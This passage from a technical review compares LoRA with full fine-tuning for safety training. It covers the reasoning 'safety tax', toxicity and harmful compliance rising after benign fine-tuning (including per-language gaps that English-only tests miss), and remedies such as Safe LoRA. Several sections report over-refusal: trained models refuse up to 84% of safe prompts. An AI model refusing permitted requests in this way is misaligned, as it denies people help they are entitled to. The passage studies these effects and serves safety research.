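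The argument is incomplete because a weight matrix of this kind usually responds at least weakly to every input direction, in which case no update can be orthogonal to all of them. The measurement covers only the strongest eight of several thousand directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.016, so an unrelated update would show a roughly similar low overlap with those eight. The high overlap after full fine-tuning is more surprising. It may well be linked to the damage, but nobody has shown that it causes the damage.

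Attempts to use orthogonality directly have brought little benefit. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) measured overlap in four ways on a 14-billion-parameter model. LoRA usually produced less overlap than full fine-tuning, but sometimes only slightly less. Penalising overlap during training didn't help consistently. Removing overlap after training made the model less safe until they scaled the update back up, and the final gains were small and varied between tasks. Other researchers have found that near-orthogonal directions added by LoRA can cause forgetting.

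### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and refusal training seems to hurt them more than ordinary chat models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax*. They started from s1.1-32B, a chat model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 16.7% to 60.4%.

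To restore safety, Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 harmful questions. Every answer consists of the same short thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Training all weights for five passes over this set took ten minutes on eight GPUs and lowered harmful compliance to 0.8%. However, average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, lower than before the model learned to reason. Training on safety examples with long chains of thought lowered accuracy by only seven points but left harmful compliance at 30.8%.

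*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ) whenever that difference is positive, where J(θ) is the reasoning score of a model with weights θ, and θ₀ are the weights before safety training. This definition counts every drop in the score as lost reasoning, including drops that occur because the model refuses questions.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. They trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten. They tested the model after each epoch, which gives a curve of safety against reasoning for each method. Most of the older experiments lack such a curve. They used Llama Guard to judge safety on 310 openly harmful questions, and tested reasoning in mathematics, science and programming.

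The LoRA had a rank of one, the lowest possible, and acted only on the feed-forward layers. It made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, whereas full fine-tuning made reasoning clearly worse. This result held for all three models and on a second set of harmful questions. The LoRA still caused small losses in some cases, such as programming for the largest model and contest mathematics for the one with 8 billion weights.

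The curves compare LoRA and full fine-tuning less fairly than they seem to, because both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005. Mou and colleagues had used a rate fifty times lower for full fine-tuning to avoid forgetting. A shared rate tends to favour LoRA, which normally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. Testing every epoch doesn't fix this, since too high a rate may do damage before the first test.

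Over-refusal also affects these scores. The standard programming test that Xue and Mirzasoleiman adapted begins each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. They removed this sentence because it led fully trained models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused, and because it cut short the reasoning models' thinking. Their version is closer to ordinary use, but if a fully trained model writes good code when given the opening sentence, some of its apparent loss of programming skill is refusal.

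### Rank, matrices and layers

Full fine-tuning changed the 14-billion-parameter model in many directions. The update's stable rank, which measures how many directions it is spread across, was roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore suspected that most of these changes were unrelated to refusal.

Their tests of LoRA support this. Rank one gave the best balance between safety and performance on contest mathematics, and nearly the best for science questions. Adding LoRA to the attention matrices brought no clear benefit. Within the feed-forward layers, training only the "up" matrix, which expands the hidden state, worked as well as training all three, and better on programming. Training only the "down" matrix, which shrinks the hidden state again, gave much worse results. Training only the middle third of the 48 layers worked almost as well as training all of them,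 while training a third nearer the beginning or end worked less well.

A rank-one update to the "up" matrices of 16 layers has about 300,000 trainable parameters, or 0.002% of the model. Teaching a model to refuse, like moderate detoxification, evidently takes very few parameters. Earlier research found that a single direction in the hidden states can largely control whether a chat model refuses, which would explain why one direction per matrix is enough.

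Xue and Mirzasoleiman's runs appear to differ in update scaling as well as rank. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, and they seem to have kept α at 16 throughout, so the multiplier falls from 16 at rank one to 4 at rank four. Mou and colleagues saw a slightly different pattern on chat models, where very low ranks tended to damage ability more and very high ranks weakened safety.

### A linear model of forgetting

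Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a much simpler model that can be solved exactly. The model is a single matrix W, which starts equal to Θ_base, a matrix that performs an old task perfectly. W then learns a new task whose correct matrix is Θ_ft. The old task stands for reasoning and the new one for refusing. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions, but the data for the new task contains a little noise in the old task's directions.

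This noise is what causes forgetting. Any response to it is an error on the new task, so full fine-tuning that runs to the end removes the response and, with it, the old skill. LoRA has only r directions to work with. If the new task needs r_ft of them, LoRA uses those first, and only the surplus r − r_ft can erase parts of the old matrix. This leads to the bound

damage to the old task ≤ C (r − r_ft) / d(Θ_base)

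plus a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small. C is the loss when the old skill is completely gone, and d is the intrinsic dimension. With σ₁ as the largest singular value of the matrix,

d(Θ) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A skill spread evenly over 100 directions has d = 100, so five surplus ranks can destroy at most 5% of it. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, then d is 103/100 = 1.03, and one surplus rank can destroy 97%. LoRA also needs enough rank to learn the new task. It should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be kept is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman believe that refusal is simple and reasoning is complex, but they didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either in a real model.

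The theory makes full fine-tuning look worse than it has to be, because it assumes training to convergence. Let s be the strength of the new task's signal, σ that of the noise, and η the learning rate. After t steps of full fine-tuning, a fraction (1 − 2ηs²)^t of the new task is still unlearned, and a fraction (1 − 2ησ²)^t of the old matrix is left. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, learning is about 100 times as fast as forgetting, so a model that has learned 99% of the new task still has about 95% of the old matrix. Even in this simple model, stopping early would avoid most of the forgetting without limiting rank.

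### Replications in 2026

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA on s1.1-7B, also using DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 99.5% but lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. QLoRA with rank 16 preserved reasoning accuracy, at 58.0%, by hardly changing the model, so the share of safe answers stayed at 38.3%.

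Weak training could explain this failure. The QLoRA run used a fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's learning rate and fewer steps. Five of its eight test scores also match the untreated model's to the last printed digit, which would be strange even after light training. The adapter may have been inactive, or the scores may contain a copying mistake. QLoRA did work with different training text, so the method could make this model safe.

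Xie and colleagues suspect that the safety tax arises because other models or people wrote the refusals. To produce that text, they had s1.1-7B rephrase every thought and answer in its own words, and kept the original wherever the attempt failed. After full fine-tuning on the rewritten text, the model scored 48.7% on reasoning and 96.3% of its answers were safe. With QLoRA, the figures were 59.2% and 98.7%. Even with every weight trainable, changing the text recovered about three quarters of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning had lost.

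The full fine-tuning baseline also used more training data than necessary. Training on ten of the original examples was enough to make 89.3% of answers safe, while reasoning accuracy kept falling as the number of examples rose from 100 to 600. Much of the loss of reasoning accuracy that LoRA avoids may therefore come from training long after the model has learned to refuse.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that studied DPO in GPT-2, used LoRA with rank 32 for all experiments in *ThinkSafe*. One of their baselines was DirectRefusal. The table shows harmful compliance on the openly harmful questions that Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used, refusals of safe XSTest prompts, and average reasoning accuracy, each before and after training.

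| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% → 11.8% | 5.2% → 83.6% | 45.0 → 40.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% → 5.8% | 1.2% → 61.6% | 64.9 → 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% → 3.2% | 0.8% → 32.0% | 74.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 1.9% | 0.4% → 37.6% | 76.1 → 78.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 82.1% → 82.8% | 0.0% → 8.4% | 53.8 → 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 63.6% → 33.6% | 1.2% → 43.6% | 69.2 → 67.6 |
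| R1-Distill-8B | 54.0% → 0.6% | 0.4% → 50.0% | 67.7 → 62.9 |

Reasoning mostly survived, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman would expect, although the smallest R1-Distill model barely learned to refuse and the middle one only halved its harmful compliance. Without full fine-tuning runs, the table can't show how much loss of reasoning LoRA avoided. The R1-Distill model with 8 billion weights refused half of the safe prompts, so a model can score well in mathematics and still have severe over-refusal, which the earlier study didn't measure.

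LoRA also does not protect reasoning from every kind of training text. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety answers written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. In their own method, each model writes its own training answers, with an instruction to refuse added only before harmful requests. On Qwen3-4B, this method lowered harmful compliance further than DirectRefusal, raised reasoning accuracy to 77.2 and kept over-refusal at 2.8%.

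Over-refusal is also a problem for Mou and colleagues' claim that LoRA needs only safety data. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), LoRA trained only on refusals made six models refuse 93% to 100% of harmful requests across five categories, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 8 billion weights, whose refusal rate on plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. The paper attributes these refusals to the jailbreak examples, not to LoRA. Mou and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests that look suspicious, although their LoRA models clearly still answered exam questions.

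Full fine-tuning might be worse in this respect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies another kind of safety training to two chat models, once by updating all weights and once with a rank-128 LoRA. The two methods differed by no more than about 0.6 points in jailbreak success and accuracy, but the LoRA models refused fewer harmless requests. They complied with 97.2% of them against 95.2% for full fine-tuning on Llama3-8B, and 94.4% against 86.1% on Gemma2-9B.

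### Why LoRA failed on a small chat model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that doesn't reason at length. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning, with a lower intrinsic dimension, and so easier for surplus ranks to damage. But Mou and colleagues found that LoRA worked well on chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The two experiments differ in almost everything else too:

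| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | one, 1.5 billion weights | four, 7 to 14 billion weights |
| Training answers | short direct refusals | safe answers written by GPT-4 |
| LoRA learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| LoRA rank | 1 | 8, or 16 for the largest model |
| Safety test | openly harmful questions | mostly jailbreaks |
| Ability tests | three sets of short language-understanding questions | knowledge, mathematics, code and conversation |

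The choice of ability tests could explain part of the conflict. The theory concerns the ability being preserved, regardless of the type of model, so mathematics might be complex enough to survive in a chat model. The conversation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Conversation depends heavily on following instructions, yet with LoRA, Qwen's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.65 to 7.64 and Llama's from 7.43 to 7.31.

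Model size seems a more likely explanation. In the *ThinkSafe* experiments, the same LoRA training made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of safe prompts and lowered its reasoning score by four points, while Qwen3-4B refused 32.0% and its score barely fell. Both are reasoning models, so the difference between chat and reasoning models can't explain this. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, needless refusals also rose more in a model with 3 billion weights than in one with 8 billion. A small model may have fewer ways to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and if it refuses a reading-comprehension question, its measured ability falls.

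One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with chat models of several sizes from one family and reasoning models trained from them, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B. They would train every model on the same refusals, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at several ranks, with the learning rate tuned for each method. They would then test each model repeatedly on mathematics and simple instructions, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. If intrinsic dimension explains the results, each model should retain mathematics better than simple instructions, and the gap should widen as the rank increases. If model size explains them, both abilities should decline in the small models but not in the large ones. If over-refusal caused the failure at 1.5 billion weights, excluding refused questions should remove most of the loss.

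## When harmless LoRA training makes a model more toxic

Developers usually detoxify a chat model before they release it. Other people then fine-tune it for tasks such as summarising conversations or answering customers, and many use LoRA because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, found that this often makes the model more toxic, even though the training text contains nothing abusive and LoRA leaves the released weights frozen.

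### Six chat models before and after Dolly

They tested six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. For the Google and Meta models, they compared the base model, which has only been pretrained, with the developer's instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models. They then trained a LoRA on each instruction-tuned model for one pass over Dolly, Databricks's public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers.

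Each model continued 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same collection with severe-toxicity scores above 0.75, and 400 prompts about race, gender, age or religion from another benchmark. The model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A hate-speech classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier detects abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, a narrower definition of toxicity than Perspective's. The table shows the share of toxic continuations, which is not comparable with the toxicity probabilities in earlier sections.

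| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After LoRA on Dolly | Severe prompts only, before and after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.8% → 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% → 11.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.5% → 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% → 10.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | n/a | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% → 10.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | n/a | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% → 11.1% |

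LoRA training on Dolly made five of the six models more toxic. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, it undid almost 90% of the toxicity reduction their developers had achieved. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its own base model.

For the statistical analysis, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell used the scores themselves rather than the share above 0.5. They assumed that the score of continuation i from model j follows a t-distribution,

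y_ij ~ t(ν, μ_j, σ_j)

and used Bayesian estimation to find the plausible range of the difference between two models' means, μ₁ − μ₂. If the range excludes zero, they call the difference credible. It was credible for every model except Llama-2-7B. However, a t-distribution gives little weight to extreme values, and here the toxic continuations are the extreme values, since most scores should be close to zero. The analysis may therefore mostly reflect small shifts among harmless continuations. The plain counts are more convincing. Even Phi-3.5-mini, which had the smallest rise of the five, went from about 94 toxic continuations to 154, which is too many for the choice of prompts to explain.

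Compression may have contributed to the rise. The names of five of the six Dolly-trained models indicate that they use weights compressed to four bits, while the names of the instruction-tuned versions do not. The sixth, Phi-3.5-mini, also became more toxic, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell also tested twelve versions that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Eight were more toxic than the developer's version and four were slightly less toxic. Toxicity rose from 1.1% to 2.4% in a version of Gemma-2B for customer support, and from 3.5% to 10.0% in a version of Phi-3-mini. On the severe prompts, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for German was less toxic than the original and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic. The uploaders did not fully document their training, so these results can't be attributed to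 LoRA. They also hadn't published any safety results that could have warned users.

### What freezing preserves

Earlier experiments asked whether training a model to be polite damages its other abilities. Here, politeness is the ability at risk. If Δ is the change that instruction tuning made to a base weight matrix, a layer with a LoRA computes

h = W_base x + Δx + BAx

LoRA training cannot alter Δ, but the new term BAx can cancel part of Δx. Suppose instruction tuning lowered an insult's logit by 3 and the LoRA raises it by 2, leaving only a third of the original reduction. Deleting the LoRA would undo this but also remove the skill it was meant to add.

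Similarly, a model can stop refusing harmful requests without losing the ability to recognise them. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a linear classifier can still detect harmfulness from a model's internal representations after benign fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest that toxicity rises because models may forget the developers' training or pick up patterns from the new data. If they forget, their toxicity should move back towards that of the base model. If they pick up new patterns, models trained on the same data should end up about equally toxic. The results fit the second explanation better. Toxicity ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the Dolly training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base model, while Llama-2-7B stayed well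 below its own, which forgetting alone would not predict. This evidence is only suggestive, because each of the six models had only one training run.

### How much the damage varies

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints, or saved versions, of fine-tuned models and found that even a choice as small as the sampling temperature substantially affected measured safety.

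The length of training also matters. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on harmless data for five passes and tested how often the models gave harmful answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and fell later. By the end of training, their two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before it, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell trained for a single pass, so they may have tested their models when they were close to their most harmful.

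Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, also saw the strongest effects after one pass. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly, translated them into eight other languages, and trained LoRAs on six models with up to four billion weights, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured compliance with 440 harmful requests rather than toxicity. After training on the English examples, Gemma-3-1B complied with 65.5% of the requests, up from 30.2%. When they weakened the update by cutting LoRA's scaling factor to a quarter, compliance rose only to 44.1%.

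The effect varied greatly by language. Training on English hardly changed how often Gemma-3-4B complied with harmful requests in English, but after training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A developer would miss this increase by testing only in English or by relying on the usual capability tests. Changes in compliance had no consistent relationship with changes in MMLU scores, and perplexity on English text showed no sign of damage.

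### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same harmless data

None of these experiments trained all the weights for comparison, but Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025) did in *SC-LoRA*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 14,700 harmless conversation summaries. They then asked 330 harmful questions and had another language model rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training | Answers rated 5 | Summary quality (ROUGE-1) |
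|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 24.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.5% | 51.4 |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 50.3 |

The model trained with LoRA summarised almost as well as the fully fine-tuned one, with less than a third of the increase in harmful answers. But the fully fine-tuned model gave only 18 harmful answers and the LoRA model 8, and Luo and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference could be due to chance. They also used the same learning rate for both methods, which tends to favour LoRA. The LoRA had a rank of 128 and 320 million trainable parameters, so the result is weak evidence about very small updates.

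*SPQR* (2025) found a similar pattern in image generators. LoRA training on harmless images often preserved safety as well as or better than full fine-tuning, and higher ranks weakened safety more.

Training fewer parameters is not always safer, though. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared LoRA, (IA)³ and two soft-prompt methods and found no consistent direction in their effects on safety overall. Safety tended to stay the same or improve with LoRA and (IA)³ and to decline with soft prompts, even though soft prompts change none of the model's layers.

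### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add some harmful requests with safe answers to the ordinary training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with a rank-4 LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made it much less harmful, and its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions stayed at 77.2%. With 2,000, it was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts.

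Bianchi and colleagues also found that training on examples with harmful requests phrased as questions was less effective at teaching the model to refuse the same kind of request phrased as a command.

Bianchi and colleagues showed that mixing safety examples into instruction data can make a model safer while it learns to follow instructions. They started from base models, which had no safety training to lose, and preserving existing safety training may take a different number of examples. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried adding safety examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, and it barely helped. However, they added only ten examples to about 50,000 ordinary instructions, or 0.02%, while the effective mixtures of Bianchi and colleagues contained 2% to 5%.

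### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues' own remedy edits a LoRA after training and needs no safety examples. It does need the weights of both the chat model and the base model it came from. For each layer, Safe LoRA computes

V = W_chat − W_base and C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. Hsu and colleagues treat V as the direction of the developer's safety training, although it also contains everything else the chat model learned after pretraining. Safe LoRA then compares the update BA with its edited version, C(BA). If the two are less similar than a chosen threshold, the edited version replaces the original. Otherwise the layer stays as it is.

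Suppose V is a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 0.3 and 0.4. Then ‖V‖ is 0.5, and C multiplies the first row of the update by 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18 and the second by 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32. A true projection onto the columns of V, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, would leave the update unchanged because those columns span the whole plane. Hsu and colleagues started with this projection but replaced it with C because C was about 250 times faster to compute.

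C can also shrink the update a great deal. For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, its multipliers average ‖V‖ / 4096, which is tiny unless chat training changed the weights enormously. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by weakening the LoRA in the selected layers, regardless of V's direction. A useful control would be to shrink the LoRA updates in those layers by the same amount without using V.

The next table shows Hsu and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Alpaca, the set of about 50,000 ordinary instructions. For harmful requests, the first column counts any answer without a refusal phrase, even a harmless one, which is why it can reach 87% while average harmfulness is only 2.25.

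| Training | Answers without a refusal | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.06 | 6.31 |
| LoRA | 86.7% | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| LoRA with ten safety examples | 80.0% | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.7% | 1.09 | 5.62 |

Safe LoRA restored almost all of the lost safety and gave the model a higher conversation score than plain LoRA did. After harmless training on conversation summaries, it also lowered the share of answers without a refusal from 9.7% to 3.9% and did not make the summaries worse. The same kind of training did so little damage to Llama-3-8B that there was almost nothing to repair.

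Later tests of Safe LoRA were less favourable. In *SaLoRA* (2025), four models trained with plain LoRA on harmless instructions gave harmful answers to 9–83% of requests. Safe LoRA lowered the rate in every case, but only to 7–67%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on four models and four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. They picked the most accurate version of each method, as a developer probably would. Safe LoRA was less harmful than plain LoRA in 11 of the 16 cases, but also less accurate in 11. On science questions, Qwen-8B was both less accurate (75.9% against 77.7%) and more harmful (9.7% against 5.7%) with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA.

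Some of Safe LoRA's largest apparent gains come from a scoring fault. After LoRA training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The model's measured harmfulness was 48.7%, against 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA made the answers more coherent, but much of the difference in measured harmfulness is unrelated to safety.

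Newer remedies work before training or while the model runs. *HyperSafe* (2026) adds a safety network with 3–4% as many parameters as the model. LoRA training had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The added network reduced it to below 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained tasks.

Luo and colleagues instead choose where LoRA starts. They record each layer's outputs on the new task and on 256 harmful questions with refusals, and compute a covariance matrix for each set. LoRA then starts from the leading directions of

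(1 − β) Cov_task − β Cov_refusal

which are active when the model summarises and quiet when it refuses. With β at 0.9, none of the 330 answers received the top harm rating, and the summaries were as good as after full fine-tuning. With β at 0.5 or 0.7, six answers did. The method only sets the starting point, and since both LoRA matrices remain trainable, a longer run could still move the update into directions that affect refusals.

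## Whether the advantage survives a fair comparison

Many of the comparisons so far used only one training run per model, the same learning rate for both methods, or a different stopping rule for each. Outside detoxification, researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more carefully, mostly on programming, mathematics and classification. Their experiments help separate the effect of freezing the weights from that of the training settings.

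### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on questions and answers about programming or mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at three ranks. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. They scored these tests using the probability the model gave to each option, so refusals and odd answer formats could not lower the result.

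| New skill | Training | Passes | Accuracy on new skill | Accuracy on old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | LoRA, rank 16 | 4 | 35.8% | 65.2% |
| Programming | LoRA, rank 64 | 4 | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| Programming | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Programming | all weights | 4 | 47.0% | 51.2% |
| Programming | all weights | 8 | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 16 | 4 | 58.0% | 61.6% |
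| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 64 | 4 | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | all weights | 2 | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | all weights | 4 | 64.2% | 59.0% |

In programming, LoRA with rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning at its best and kept 18.5 points more accuracy on the old abilities. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier would not have closed this gap, because after one pass over the training data the fully trained model's accuracy on the old abilities had already dropped to 59.5%, lower than LoRA's after four passes.

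In mathematics, LoRA's advantage disappears. When both models scored 59.9% on old abilities, the fully fine-tuned model scored 1.6 points higher on mathematics problems than the rank-256 LoRA model, though this difference could be chance because each setting had only one training run. Full fine-tuning had a clearer lead after training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text. It scored 29.3% on the mathematics test against 20.2% for LoRA, with almost equal accuracy on old abilities.

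Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks do better in mathematics than in code because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text. Polite web text is even closer, so if the size of LoRA's advantage depends on how unfamiliar the new text is, the advantage should be small for domain-adaptive detoxification. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with adapters on all but their largest model. Training on a thousand identical refusals departs further from pretraining, and the reported advantage there is larger.

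LoRA also preserved old abilities better than two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training, and attention dropout randomly switches off some attention links. In their programming experiments, Biderman and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models forgot about as much with either method as without it.

### New directions that cause forgetting

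*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training in such models, including the Llama-2-7B versions from the previous experiment. A singular vector of the trained matrix counts as an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below some threshold. Among the ten strongest vectors of each matrix, LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

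To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix:

W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1) σ u vᵀ

Here u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics with a rank-256 LoRA, λ = 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting, measured as loss on text like that used in pretraining, and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 0.1%. With rank 16, the same setting undid almost half of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, so some intruders also contribute to the new skill. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

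In most of these comparisons, LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both had learned the new task equally well. Intruders therefore can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets, but they help explain why some LoRAs forget more than others. On RoBERTa, a small model for classification, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting with plain LoRA. Penalizing changes that matter to the old abilities recovered about four points of the loss.

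Intruder dimensions also accumulate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next, its performance on earlier tasks fell faster than a fully fine-tuned model's did. The lowest-rank LoRAs did worst. Mou and colleagues saw little loss over three rounds of LoRA refusal training, but those rounds all taught much the same behaviour. A developer who merges a detoxification LoRA and then several unrelated ones might see a larger loss.

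### Two meanings of orthogonal

These findings don't necessarily contradict Mou and colleagues' argument that LoRA's near-orthogonal updates preserve other abilities, because the two teams measured different things. Mou and colleagues compared only the strongest input directions of the update and the original matrix, regardless of the update's size. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest output directions of the whole trained matrix with all the original ones. An update in a little-used direction would score well on the first measure whether it was weak or strong, but it could produce an intruder among the top ten only if it was strong.

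An intruder also overlaps with the original directions, although its similarity to each is low. A vector spread equally over all axes has a similarity of 0.5 with each axis in four dimensions, but only 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. Because the original singular vectors span the whole space, the squared similarities add up to one. If no similarity exceeds 0.1, the intruder must overlap with at least 100 original directions, and a strong intruder can disturb all of them slightly.

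Low overlap with the strongest directions may therefore protect a model as long as the update stays small. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where forgetting begins once the low-rank update exceeds a threshold size. Low overlap alone is weak evidence that a detoxification LoRA is harmless.

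### Perplexity after training on family relations

A recent comparison of perplexity appears to favor LoRA overwhelmingly. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 short stories about family relations, each ending in a one-word answer. They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

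| Model | Untreated | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 24.4 | 24.9 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 14.2 | 14.5 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 23.5 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 14.6 | 137.3 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 10.7 | 20.7 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 9.1 | 9.8 | over 1,000 |

Full fine-tuning ruined every model, but the settings were extreme for that method. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0002 for 20 passes, and training rewarded only the final word of each story. Biderman and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning worked best at rates 4 to 20 times lower, though with a different model and optimiser. Curth and colleagues ran the experiment to study how models use their layers, and they did not try to preserve the fully fine-tuned models.

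LoRA barely affected GPT-2 but badly damaged the smaller Pythia models. Curth and colleagues think this is because, on Pythia, they also attached LoRA to the matrix that produces the attention output. Size must matter too, since the largest Pythia model had the same LoRA placement and its perplexity rose by less than 10%.

### Classifying unsafe prompts

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, controlled the comparison much more tightly. They trained models to classify a user's prompt as safe or unsafe, a job that companies give to a small filter in front of a chatbot. The experiment tests whether LoRA learns this safety task as well as full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't measure toxic output or the loss of other abilities.

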